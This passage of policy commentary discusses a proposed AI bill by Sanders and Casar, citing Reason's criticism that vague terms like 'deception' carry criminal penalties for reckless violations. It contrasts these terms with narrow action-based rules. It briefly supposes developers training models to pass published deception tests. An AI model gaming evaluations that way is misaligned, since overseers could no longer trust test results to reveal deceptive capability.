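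Vague definitions matter most when violators can go to prison. Reason points out that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be guilty of ignoring a risk that its model had a forbidden characteristic. Deception is one such characteristic, and almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie. Cautious companies would avoid building models that might violate the law, while others would take the risk and hire better lawyers. The department could publish tests that settle what counts as deception or acceleration, but developers would then train their models to pass them.

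A law that restricted specific actions would be easier to obey. For example, a bookkeeper, a bank and a judge could understand a rule that software may not send a payment until the account holder approves it, and every drafting assistant would remain legal. But this rule would do almost nothing about the dangers that led Sanders and Casar to write their bill, because a model that can design a weapon does not need access to a bank account to do so.
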